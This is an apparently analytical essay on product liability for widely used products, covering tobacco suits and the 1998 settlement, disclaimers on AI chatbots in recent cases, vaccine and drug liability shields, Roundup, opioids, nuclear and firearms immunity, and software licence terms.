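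Cipollone's lawyers spent about $650,000 in cash and $2.9 million worth of their time. If the $400,000 verdict had stood, they would have earned $133,000 from a one-third fee. *Time* magazine estimated that the industry spent at least $75 million defending that one case. Michael Pertschuk, an anti-smoking advocate, estimated that the industry was spending $600 million a year on the 50 or so cases then pending. The suits were costly to the industry even though it paid no damages. But safer cigarettes would not have lowered these costs, so the costs gave the industry a reason to discourage lawsuits and hardly any reason to reduce harm.

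### What changed in the 1990s

In February 1994 David Kessler, head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said he had growing evidence that cigarette makers controlled nicotine levels to satisfy smokers' addiction. He relied mainly on a document from the *Cipollone* case. That spring the press obtained leaked papers from Brown & Williamson, a major cigarette maker. They indicated that the company had withheld findings about addiction and disease and that its lawyers had helped manage its research. In April the heads of seven cigarette companies testified under oath to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

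These papers mattered because the common-knowledge defense works poorly against fraud claims, which *Cipollone* had left open. A company cannot easily argue that all its customers understood a danger it was working to make them doubt. Suits soon multiplied, and the number R.J. Reynolds faced rose from 68 in July 1995 to 448 in August 1997.

States also began to sue for their own losses. Mississippi went first, in May 1994, demanding that the companies repay what it had spent on treating poor smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance program. Its attorney general did not sue on the smokers' behalf, because the companies could then have used the same defenses against the state as against the smokers. The state argued that its taxpayers had not chosen to smoke. In February 1995 a judge agreed and barred the companies from using assumption of risk as a defense. Florida's legislature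 had already passed a law in 1994 that barred the defense against the state's own claim. By 1997, 41 states had sued.

This legal theory was still uncertain when the cases settled. A West Virginia judge had dismissed eight of that state's ten claims, and Florida's highest court had upheld Florida's law by four votes to three. The companies had not lost any state case at trial, and Viscusi and Hersch (2010), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, found no apparent reason for them to settle. Viscusi and Hersch also dispute that smoking cost the states money. They estimate that each pack added 58 cents to the country's medical bills in 1995, but that smokers' early deaths saved so much in pensions and nursing care that governments and insurers saved a net 32 cents per pack. Mississippi called this reasoning "ghoulish" in its court papers. The objection to the states' damages has some force,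 but crediting a company for its customers' early deaths would reward it for selling a deadlier product.

People who had never smoked also had claims, and the old defenses did not apply to them. About 60,000 nonsmoking flight attendants sued over the smoke they had breathed at work, according to the federal health department's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*. In 1997 the companies agreed to support a ban on smoking on flights to and from the United States and to pay $300 million, which went to medical research and not to the attendants.

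Individual smokers did better than before but still lost most of their cases. Douglas and colleagues found that plaintiffs won 31 of the 75 cases that reached a verdict from 1995 to 2005, and that only seven plaintiffs had collected money, a total of $115 million. Philip Morris alone faced 3,385 individual suits in 2000.

A Florida jury later found that the companies were negligent, had hidden the dangers and had sold defective cigarettes. In 2006 the state's highest court threw out the jury's $145 billion punitive award but let each smoker in the group suit rely on those findings in an individual suit. About 8,000 sued, and plaintiffs won 71 of the first 105 trials. Sharing the proof helped smokers greatly, as the argument that scale strengthens liability predicts, but they had to wait half a century for a court to allow it.

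### The 1998 settlement

In November 1998 the four largest cigarette makers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. The other four had already settled separately. The companies promised about $250 billion over the first 25 years, with payments to continue after that, and accepted limits on their marketing. In return the states gave up their claims. Smokers kept the right to sue, although the companies had sought protection from class actions and punitive damages. The states could spend the money however they liked, according to the American Cancer Society's *The Master Settlement Agreement, 1998*.

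The annual payments rise and fall with cigarette sales. Viscusi and Hersch calculate that in the mid-2000s the payments came to 33 cents a pack, or 40 cents with the four separate settlements, and that smokers bore most of the cost through higher prices. The agreement worked like a tax on future smoking. A new company that had deceived nobody had to pay at the same rate, and so would the maker of a perfectly safe cigarette. In Shavell's terms, the payments reduce the activity level but do not raise the care level, because a company cannot lower its bill by making each cigarette less harmful.

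The 40-cent charge was also small compared with the harm. In separate work, Viscusi and Hersch valued the risk of early death from smoking at $222 a pack for men and $94 for women, so the charge was less than half of one percent of either figure. Very few smokers sue for the rest of the harm. According to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, a Los Angeles jury calculated that only one in 28,000 Californians with a disease caused by tobacco ever sues. It multiplied a typical award by 28,000 and ordered Philip Morris to pay $28 billion in punitive damages, much as economists recommend when most victims never sue. The trial judge cut this to $28 million.

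An earlier proposal, which died in the Senate in 1998, would have given the companies a more direct reason to reduce harm. They would have owed up to $2 billion a year if youth smoking did not fall by 30 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten. The final agreement left out these penalties.

Prices rose at once, by 45 cents a pack, or 21 percent. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *On 20th Anniversary of State Tobacco Settlement (the MSA)* puts the companies' increases from 1998 to 2000 at more than $1.10 a pack, well above the cost of the payments alone. *Litigation and the Political Clout of the Tobacco Companies* estimates that state cigarette taxes were also about 10 cents higher than they would otherwise have been, which suggests that the lawsuits weakened the industry in state legislatures. But Viscusi and Hersch (2009), in an earlier version of their paper, report that the industry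 increased its marketing budget and spent most of the added money on discounts, which offset some of the price increase.

The effect on smoking is harder to measure. *The Effect of the 1998 Master Settlement on Prenatal Smoking*, which uses records of 10 million births, finds that smoking during pregnancy fell by much less than the 7 to 21 percent that earlier research implied the price increase would cause. Teenagers may have responded more. The share of high school students who had smoked in the past month fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 22 percent in 2003. Over the same years, states also raised taxes, restricted smoking in public places and ran anti-smoking advertising campaigns, so the settlement accounts for only part of that decline.

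The agreement also gave the states a stake in the companies' survival. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a $10.1 billion verdict. Attorneys general from dozens of states asked for a smaller bond because a bankrupt company could not keep up its payments to them, and the judge reduced it. Lawmakers and officials may protect an industry because the government needs its money, even when they want fewer people to use its product.

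### Liability and the decline in smoking

| Year | Adults who smoked | Litigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 42 percent | Eleven years of suits, nothing paid |
| 1980 | 33.5 percent | Few new suits, nothing paid |
| 1988 | 28 percent | Jury awards $400,000 in *Cipollone*, later overturned |
| 1995 | 24.7 percent | States are suing, no smoker has collected |
| 1998 | 24 percent | Master Settlement Agreement |
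| 2005 | 21 percent | Seven plaintiffs have collected $115 million |

Cigarette consumption per adult peaked in 1963. By 1995 the smoking rate had fallen by about two-fifths, and no smoker had yet collected any damages, so damage payments cannot have caused that fall. Lawsuits may have contributed a little through publicity.

These dates do not prove that courts had to wait for smoking to become unpopular. Viscusi and Hersch note that the state suits came at a time of growing hostility to tobacco. But smoking had already become much less common by 1988, when the *Cipollone* jury still put 80 percent of the blame on the smoker. The leaked papers and the new plaintiffs came later and fit the timing of the change better. Because the population grew, the number of smokers fell only from about 50 million in 1965 to about 47 million in 1995, though their share of voters and jurors shrank.

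Smoking also takes decades to cause cancer, which would have delayed successful suits against any company. The tobacco record is good evidence that makers of a very common product can escape liability for a long time when users know in general terms that it is dangerous. It is weaker evidence that common use was the reason, since secrecy, slow disease and expensive defense lawyers all helped the companies avoid liability.

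### "Can make mistakes"

Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, compares the current suits against AI companies with the state tobacco cases. States first sued cigarette makers 40 years after the first smoker did, while Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, less than four years after the company released ChatGPT. Like cigarette makers, AI companies can argue that everyone knows the risk. OpenAI, for example, displays a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information.

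Few courts have ruled on such notices. In the most relevant case, a journalist asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely reported that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen the warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and soon established that the story was false. The judge also found that Walters had not proved negligence or suffered any damage, so OpenAI might have won without the warnings.

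In 2024 a Canadian tribunal awarded Jake Moffatt about C$650 because Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that another page on its website gave the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have known to trust one part of the site over another. However, the airline was speaking to its own customer about its own prices, and it had not warned him that the chatbot made mistakes.

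Notices that a model can make mistakes protect users much less than they might seem to. Suppose one in every hundred of a model's answers to medical questions is wrong. A user who asks a hundred questions knows that about one answer is probably wrong, but not which one. A smoker who knows the danger can avoid it by not smoking, but this user would have to check all hundred answers, which defeats much of the purpose of asking. The defense that users knew the risk makes more sense when checking is easy. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. They could have found the problem in minutes by looking the cases up.

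*Grinnell* also suggests that a general warning does not cover every danger. The Texas court separated the risk of disease from the risk of addiction because addiction undermines the choice the defense depends on. A user who knows that a chatbot gets facts wrong may not know that weeks of conversation could deepen a delusion or make him emotionally dependent on it. A jury could reasonably decide that a warning that the chatbot "can make mistakes" did not warn him of those dangers.

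Public familiarity may even work against AI developers over time. People expected less safety from cigarettes as they learned more about them, but they may expect more from AI models as the models improve, and check the answers less often. The consumer-expectations test would then become stricter as the technology spread. Under the risk-utility test, common knowledge would be only one factor, as it was for Grinnell's design claim. American Tobacco won that claim because no safer cigarette existed. An AI developer will find it hard to make the same argument if a filter or conversation monitoring would have prevented the harm.

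None of these arguments concerns people who never used the product. Assumption of risk depends on the plaintiff's own knowledge and choice. If a contractor relies on a model's faulty calculation and a balcony falls on a pedestrian, the pedestrian has assumed no risk. The developer can still argue that the contractor caused the accident by not checking the calculation. That may shift much of the blame to the contractor, but a developer that warns everyone about mistakes will struggle to claim that it could not foresee one. Walters was also a third party, but the journalist's awareness counted against him only because a false statement does little harm to a reputation if nobody believes it, whereas a falling balcony injures a pedestrian regardless of what anyone believes.

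Children are also less able to accept a risk knowingly. South Korea's Supreme Court rejected a claim that cigarette makers had given inadequate warnings, reasoning that the dangers were widely known. *Epidemiological evidence in law* objects that many long-term smokers start as children, before they fully understand the danger, and are addicted by the time they do. American courts generally judge a child's carelessness by what is reasonable for someone of that age, and minors can usually cancel contracts, which weakens any defense based on a website's terms of use. In the suit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT, OpenAI has nevertheless argued that he broke its terms.

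Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, displayed a notice that everything the characters said was made up. Sewell Setzer, who was fourteen, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with one of the chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of his mother's claims against the company to go forward. The company later settled, so no jury decided whether a fourteen-year-old who had read the notice understood what the conversations could do to him.

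## Pharmaceuticals and legal protection for products society depends on

Lawsuits that drive a medicine such as a vaccine off the market can hurt more people than the medicine did, which gives courts and legislatures a good reason to protect its maker. That reason doesn't apply to cigarettes, because nobody would have died if lawsuits had driven them off the market.

In the United States, a maker does not always become harder to sue as society comes to depend on its product. The law strongly protects the makers of childhood vaccines, which nearly everyone receives, and of generic drugs, which fill about nine in ten prescriptions. But Vioxx and opioid painkillers were also very widely used, and the companies that sold them paid billions of dollars. Legal protection can also come before dependence, as when Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability before any full-scale commercial power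 plant had opened.

### Comment k and the prescribing doctor

Section 402A, which excuses good tobacco, also excuses some medicines. Comment k covers "unavoidably unsafe" products, which nobody yet knows how to make safe for their intended use. Its main example is the Pasteur treatment for rabies, which sometimes did serious damage but was worth giving because rabies itself was fatal. A seller who makes such a product properly and gives proper warnings is not strictly liable for the injuries it causes. This protection doesn't depend on how many people use the product. Few people ever needed the rabies treatment, and comment k also covers many new or experimental drugs.

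In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), California's Supreme Court applied comment k to every prescription drug. It feared that strict liability would raise prices and keep drugs off the market, citing the whooping cough vaccine as an example. Many other courts decide drug by drug whether a safer version was possible. Under either approach, makers are still liable for harm from contaminated batches and inadequate warnings, and most drug suits are about warnings.

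Under the learned-intermediary rule, a drug maker usually has to warn only the doctor who prescribes the drug. The rule assumes that the doctor understands the drug and the patient and will pass on what matters. It makes lawsuits harder to win, because the patient has to show that a better warning would have changed what the doctor did. If the doctor already knew of the risk, the claim usually fails.

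Mass distribution can remove this protection. Glynn Davis took an oral polio vaccine at a mass immunization clinic in Montana and became paralyzed. No doctor had weighed the risk for him, so in *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968) a federal appeals court held that the maker had to make sure recipients themselves were warned. In 1999 New Jersey's Supreme Court made another exception, for drugs that companies advertise directly to patients. Both courts made companies easier to sue in response to practices that reached more people. A developer whose chatbot answers the public directly also has no doctor between it and its users.

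### What approval by a regulator is worth

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a company to test a drug on patients and get its label approved before selling it. Courts have generally treated these requirements, like other safety regulation, as a minimum, so meeting them does not by itself protect a company from liability. In 1995, Michigan instead barred most suits over FDA-approved drugs, but its legislature repealed that law in 2023.

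*The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010) argues that having both lawsuits and a regulator can be wasteful. Suppose the threat of lawsuits alone would lead a company to make a drug that harms one patient in 10,000. If the FDA insists on one in 20,000, lawsuits make the drug more expensive but no safer. If the FDA accepts one in 5,000, lawsuits make the drug both safer and more expensive, so ending them could leave patients better or worse off. Philipson and colleagues think the FDA's standard is usually the stricter one, partly because companies seldom run more trials than the agency demands.

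But the FDA approves a drug before it is widely used. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only about a 26 percent chance of producing at least one case. Among 10 million patients, the drug would kill 1,000. Evidence about rare reactions therefore comes after approval, and the maker is often the first to see it. Lawsuits give the maker a reason to act on that evidence, and that reason should get stronger as more patients take the drug.

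### The whooping-cough vaccine

In the 1970s American infants received DTP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). It contained whole killed pertussis bacteria and often caused fever and occasionally convulsions. In 1982 a television documentary, *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, reported that it also caused permanent brain damage. According to *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023), suits against the three makers rose from 4 to 73 between 1980 and 1984, and the average amount plaintiffs demanded rose from $10.8 million to $46.5 million.

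Later research gave the brain-damage claims little support. In 2006 Australian researchers studied 14 patients whose brain damage had followed vaccination and found that 11 of them carried mutations in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy. The makers probably faced suits largely over harm their vaccine had not caused. Greater care in making it would not have prevented that harm, so the suits could do little to improve safety.

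Liability did affect the price of the DTP vaccine. Manning (1994), in *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines*, compared DTP with DT, a similar vaccine without the pertussis component. In 1975 a dose of DTP cost 76 cents and a dose of DT 74 cents. The gap hardly changed until 1982, then grew to $14.58 by 1986, when it made up nearly 96 percent of the price of DTP. The pertussis component cost almost nothing to produce, so Manning attributed the gap to liability.

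Two of the three makers stopped selling DTP. The third, Lederle, estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. A judgment-proof company gains little from extra precautions, but it can escape future suits by leaving the market. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked doctors to postpone booster doses for older children. One of the two companies that had left later returned, so by 1986 the country had two makers of DTP, one of polio vaccine and one of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Kim and colleagues note that rising production costs and a small market had also pushed companies out.

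Manning (1996) estimated that by 1985 the change in liability had reduced the number of children properly immunized against polio and the three diseases that DTP prevents by about a million. Vaccination also protects people whom the children would otherwise infect, so a price that includes the cost of every injury but none of this benefit is too high. Shavell's worry about strict liability for activities that benefit outsiders applies to vaccines more clearly than to almost anything else.

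### The 1986 Act

Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986, with support from a group of parents who believed a vaccine had injured their children. The Act created a no-fault program, which began taking claims in 1988. An injured person has to go through the program before suing a vaccine maker for more than $1,000. The federal government defends the claim instead of the maker, and a special master decides it. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon after vaccination each must appear. If the claimant's injury matches the table, the special master normally presumes the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the claimant has to prove causation. No claimant has to prove carelessness or a defect.

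A tax on each dose pays for the awards, and the program usually pays the claimant's lawyer even if the claim fails. Awards for death and for pain and suffering cannot exceed $250,000 each, a limit Congress has not raised since the program began.

At first the tax roughly matched each vaccine's expected liability costs, at $4.56 for a dose of DTP and 6 cents for a dose of DT. Since 1998 it has been 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against, whatever the vaccine's risk. As with the tobacco settlement, a maker cannot lower its payments by selling a safer product.

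A claimant who rejects the program's decision can still sue the maker, but the Act limits the claims. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within a day of receiving DTP in 1992, when she was six months old. The government had removed her condition from the table a month before her parents filed, and the special master rejected their claim. They then sued Wyeth, which now owned Lederle's vaccine business, arguing that the company should have sold a safer design.

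The Act protects vaccine makers from suits over side effects that were "unavoidable" despite proper preparation and warnings. The family argued that a side effect is avoidable if a better design would have prevented it, which is how many courts read comment k. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected this argument, six to two. Justice Antonin Scalia took the vaccine's design as given and asked only whether a properly made dose with a proper warning would still have caused the injury. According to SCOTUSblog's *Vaccine manufacturers immunized from design-defect liability*, the ruling ended all design claims over vaccine side effects, probably including thousands by parents who blamed vaccines for autism.

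Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent of a "regulatory vacuum," since the FDA does not require a vaccine to have the safest available design. The history of DTP partly answers this concern. During the 1990s, American doctors switched to a version made from purified parts of the bacterium, which causes fewer reactions, even though makers already had much of their protection. But Japan had used such a vaccine since 1981, and the Supreme Court had not yet ruled out design claims. This one case does not show how quickly makers would improve a vaccine the public did not already fear.

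### After the Act

Philipson and colleagues found that the inflation-adjusted, pre-tax price of DTP fell by 34 percent from 1988 to 1995. Prices of the vaccines against measles, mumps and rubella also fell, but prices of two vaccines that had attracted few lawsuits did not. Philipson and colleagues also compared reports of suspected side effects for vaccines introduced before and after the program. The older vaccines had 15.4 reports per 100,000 doses and the newer ones 9.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. This comparison is weak evidence about safety because anyone can file a report without proving that the vaccine caused the problem, and because the newer vaccines protect against different diseases.

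Kim and colleagues compared protected vaccines with others from 1980 to 1995. The Act increased output by about 4 million doses a year for each protected vaccine, but they found no reliable effect on prices or the number of clinical trials. When Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, began paying for certain vaccines, output rose by as much as 20 million doses a year and companies ran about three more trials per vaccine. Only four vaccines in each group received the new policy, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Protection from lawsuits seems to have helped keep old vaccines in production, while Medicare's payments seem to have done more to encourage research on new ones.

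Injured people did better in some ways under the program. Makers paid an average of about $420,000 per claim from 1980 to 1985, while the program's awards averaged about $1 million through 2009, both in 2008 dollars. Manning estimated that before the Act, makers spent between $7 and $22 on legal and administrative expenses for every $1 that reached a victim. The program spent about 6 cents on claimants' lawyers for each dollar it awarded, not counting the government's own costs.

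By September 2025 the program had decided 25,026 claims, compensated 12,019 of them and paid out $4.89 billion, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), an overview by the health policy research organization KFF. But the Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom (2015), in *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts*, found that a program Congress had meant to be quick and cooperative had become slow and adversarial. The law still allows only eight special masters, though the number of claims filed each year has more than doubled in two decades.

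### Protection that depends on a recommendation

In one respect, the Act's protection does depend on how widely a vaccine is used. A vaccine can join the program only if the CDC recommends it for routine use in children or pregnant women, it is listed on the Vaccine Injury Table, and Congress taxes it. A vaccine that officials want every child to receive can therefore gain protection that a vaccine for a few travelers cannot.

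In January 2026 the CDC stopped recommending six vaccines for all children. A federal judge in Massachusetts suspended the change in March, and the government appealed. The Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026) explains that if the change took effect, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., might try to remove a vaccine, such as the flu vaccine, from the injury table. Injured people could then sue the maker directly, and the maker might still owe the tax, because only Congress can repeal it. The Act does not clearly give the secretary the power to remove a vaccine, and no court has decided whether he has it.

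Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in response to the ruling, recommending fewer vaccines for most children. Other critics want the program to pay for more injuries. A petition filed in 2026 asks Kennedy to add hundreds to the table, and George Washington University's *Public Health Law and Policy Experts Urge Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr* (2026) describes scholars' objection that the evidence does not come close to justifying the additions. Kennedy has also argued for including autism, although no credible evidence links it to vaccines. KFF reports concerns that paying for such a common condition could bankrupt the fund. Makers would then lose the arrangement that made their protection politically acceptable, even if nobody had repealed it.

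### Brand-name and generic drugs

Ordinary prescription drugs have no such program. In 2000 a Vermont clinic injected Diana Levine with Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and she lost her hand and forearm. The label warned of this danger but did not forbid the method of injection. A jury awarded her $7.4 million, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict six to three in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). FDA rules let a brand-name maker strengthen a warning before the agency approves the change, so Wyeth could have done so without violating federal law. Federal law would have preempted the claim only if there were clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

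Generic drug makers have much more protection. Under a 1984 law they can skip most clinical trials, but they must use the same active ingredient and the same label as the brand-name drug. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy took a generic stomach medicine for years and developed a severe movement disorder. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) the Court held, five to four, that federal law preempted their claims because the makers could not have changed the label on their own. Justice Clarence Thomas admitted that, from the women's perspective, the difference from Levine's case "makes little sense."

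*Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013) extended this protection to claims of defective design. Karen Bartlett took Mutual's generic painkiller for her shoulder, and a reaction destroyed about two-thirds of her skin and left her nearly blind. A jury awarded her more than $21 million. The appeals court reasoned that Mutual could have avoided liability by not selling the drug. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, again five to four, because a company can always stop selling, so accepting it would mean that federal law almost never preempts a claim.

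That ruling limits Ramakrishnan's argument that a jury can find it careless to release a product at all, because the argument fails against a seller whose federal approval preempts the claim. Frontier AI developers have no such approval, although some bills in Congress would override state law in other ways.

As a drug ages, most of its users switch to generics, whose makers they can hardly sue. Suppose the brand-name version fills one prescription in ten. Even if every injured brand-name patient sued and won, the makers would pay for only a tenth of the harm from a bad label. The brand-name maker writes the warning that generics copy, but it has little reason to consider patients who take generics. California and Massachusetts let some generic users sue the brand-name maker, but most states that have considered the question do not.

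Generic drugs are one of the best examples of liability share falling as a product becomes common. But their makers' legal protection is a side effect of a law meant to make copies cheap, and the Court was not trying to protect drugs that society depends on.

### Roundup

In its latest ruling on warnings, *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (June 25, 2026), the Supreme Court held, seven to two, that federal law preempted a claim over the weedkiller Roundup. John Durnell, a Missouri man with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, had won $1.25 million from Monsanto for its failure to warn that Roundup could cause cancer. Federal law bars states from imposing pesticide label requirements "in addition to or different from" its own, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning.

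Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026) reports that the ruling blocked thousands of lawsuits. Ebner's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), written for a legal group that welcomed the decision, calls Roundup the world's most widely used herbicide. Congress passed the clause behind the protection in 1972, two years before Roundup went on sale, so the product's popularity did not create it. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, had also agreed in 2020 to pay roughly $10 billion to settle claims, so wide use had already led to very large settlement costs.

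The law firm Dechert reads the opinion as applying to other products whose federal statutes have similar clauses, including over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods. The effect on injured customers may be smaller than this reading suggests, because the statutes on over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics expressly preserve product liability suits. No similar clause covers prescription drugs, so the ruling leaves *Levine* in place.

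### Vioxx and opioids

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. More than 80 million people had taken it by September 2004, when the company withdrew it because a clinical trial had found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck won most of the cases that went to trial, but in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 27,000 suits. The suits were worth funding because so many people had taken the drug.

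Even so, Merck probably paid for only part of the harm. A team led by David Graham, an FDA scientist, estimated that Vioxx caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The settlement comes to between $35,000 and $55,000 per case, which is less than many victims would have lost in wages and medical bills. FDA approval did not protect Merck from suits claiming that it had played down the risk.

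American doctors wrote about 255 million opioid prescriptions in 2012. Individual lawsuits by people who became addicted had mostly failed because the companies blamed the plaintiffs for misusing the drugs. As with tobacco, states and cities then sued over their own costs. They accused makers of misleading doctors about addiction, and distributors and pharmacies of ignoring suspicious orders. The companies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion, including $26 billion from Johnson & Johnson and three distributors. In 2025, a judge approved a further plan under which Purdue Pharma and its owners, the Sackler family, are to pay up to $7.4 billion.

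The harm was far larger than the settlements. A congressional committee estimated that the opioid crisis cost nearly $1.5 trillion in 2020 alone, although illegal fentanyl caused most of the deaths by then. The settlements nevertheless show that drug companies have only narrow protection. Preemption can defeat a claim that an approved label or design was inadequate, but it does little for a company that has misled doctors or broken the rules on distribution.

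### Industries that won protection early

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957, three months before the country's first full-scale commercial nuclear power plant started up. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, while a government study estimated that a major accident could cause up to $7 billion of property damage. Companies that built reactors said they would not go ahead without protection. The Act added $500 million of government money and capped total liability at $560 million. Congress later replaced the government's share with payments from all reactor owners, raising the total to about $16 billion. In 2024, when nuclear power was long established, Congress extended the Act to 2065.

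The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 also protected products before anyone used them. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress worried that companies would not develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies if they could be sued over them. The Act gives makers immunity except for willful misconduct, and sends injured people to a separate fund that requires more proof than the childhood program. By March 2026, that fund had received 10,981 claims over COVID-19 vaccines and found 95 eligible for payment. Americans received more than 670 million doses of those vaccines, but the immunity became law 15 years before the first dose.

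Gun makers won legal protection without a comparable threat to supply. From 1998 more than 30 cities and counties sued them, partly in imitation of the tobacco cases. In 2005, when between a third and two-fifths of American households had a gun, Congress barred most suits against makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with guns. The National Rifle Association, the country's best-known gun-rights group, had made the law a priority. Supporters argued that legal costs could ruin an industry that also supplies the military, but no shortage like the one in 1984 had occurred. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously relied on the law to stop a suit by Mexico. The law has exceptions, including one for companies that knowingly break marketing laws. Families of children and staff killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used that exception to sue the rifle maker Remington, whose insurers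 paid them $73 million in 2022.

### Spread, threats to leave, and lobbying

| Product | Use at the time | Threat to supply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood vaccines, 1986 | Nearly every child | Makers had already left | No-fault fund, limits on suits |
| Nuclear power, 1957 | No full-scale commercial plant | Builders refused to go ahead | Cap on liability |
| Emergency vaccines and drugs, 2005 | Many did not yet exist | Companies might not develop them | Immunity except for willful misconduct |
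| Firearms, 2005 | A third or more of households | Little evidence | Bar on most suits over crimes |
| Generic drugs, 2011 and 2013 | Most prescriptions | None | No claims over most warnings or designs |
| Vioxx | Over 80 million people | Other painkillers available | $4.85 billion settlement |
| Opioids | 255 million prescriptions a year | None that moved lawmakers | More than $50 billion in settlements |

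A product did not need to be widely used to get legal protection, since nuclear power had it from the start. Wide use also failed to secure protection for the makers of Vioxx, opioids and asbestos. Asbestos was in millions of buildings, and its makers and their insurers asked Congress for a no-fault fund in 2005. The bill failed in the Senate the next year, and dozens of asbestos companies went bankrupt.

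A credible threat to stop supplying a valuable product explains more of the cases. It fits vaccines, nuclear power and emergency medicines. It also explains why Merck got no help, since patients could switch to other painkillers. Widespread use matters because losing a product that everyone uses does more harm, but the loss also has to be likely. Congress also protected the makers of small aircraft in 1994, after production had collapsed.

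Threats to leave a market are hard to separate from lobbying, because companies know better than legislators whether they would really leave. The vaccine makers' threat was credible because doctors were already short of doses. The reactor builders' threat was never tested, since Congress gave them what they asked for. The firearms industry's experience suggests that a well-organized industry can win protection with hardly any threat. Money and lobbyists do not always succeed, however, as the tobacco and asbestos industries show.

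For AI developers, this makes the number of users less important than whether those users could switch to another company's model. Several companies sell comparable models, so one company's threat to withdraw should worry Congress less than Lederle's did. A joint threat from all of them would be more serious, and so would a fear that lawsuits would make the United States fall behind China in AI. Congress could act on that fear regardless of how many people used the models.

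## Software, a mass product with little liability

Software companies have seldom needed to threaten to leave the market, because American courts have rarely made them pay for defects. According to Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, a developer faces essentially no tort liability if a flaw shuts down a business, exposes its customers' data or lets in a criminal who demands a ransom.

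In 1984 about 8 percent of American households had a computer, and by 2000 about half did. Most of the legal barriers behind this near-immunity predate 1984, which suggests that software's spread did not cause it.

### License terms

Under the terms in the 1981 manual for the Apple II, an early home computer, Apple sold its software "as is" and the buyer bore the entire risk of defects. Apple accepted no liability for damage, even if it had been warned that the damage was possible. *Consumer Remedies for Defective Computer Software* (Cronin, 1985) reprinted these terms as typical of the industry, at a time when individual Americans owned only about 621,000 personal computers.

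Buyers could usually read such terms only after paying and opening the box, so it was unclear whether they had agreed to them. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that the terms bind a buyer who could have read them and returned the product. The court thought ordinary sales would become impractical if sellers had to present every term before taking payment.

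In 1993 the construction company Mortenson used a program made by Timberline to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew of the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. Washington's Supreme Court nevertheless ruled in 2000 that the license limited Mortenson's damages to the price of the program.

Carmakers had lost a similar argument in *Henningsen*, when New Jersey's highest court refused to enforce their standard warranty against an injured driver. The kind of harm explains much of the difference. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every state, courts presume it is unconscionable for a seller of consumer goods to exclude liability for bodily injury, but they don't presume this about commercial loss, which is what software usually causes.

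Mass selling did help software companies impose these terms. A company that writes a program for one hospital has to negotiate with the hospital's lawyers, while a company with a million customers can give them all the same terms and refuse to negotiate. Developers of open-source software, which anyone may use and modify for free, also disclaim liability. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) describes a long tradition of not punishing careless work by open-source contributors, many of whom are unpaid or anonymous.

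### The economic-loss rule

The economic-loss rule generally bars people from suing in tort over purely financial loss caused by someone else's carelessness. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock company damaged a ship's propeller, and the Supreme Court refused to compensate the ship's charterers for the two weeks they could not use it. Courts fear that a single careless act could otherwise lead to unlimited claims from strangers.

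Courts have a different reason for applying the rule to customers, who can bargain over such losses in their contracts. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that had chartered supertankers sued the maker of the ships' faulty turbines. The Supreme Court held that when a product damages only itself, the buyer should look to contract law to recover repair costs and lost income.

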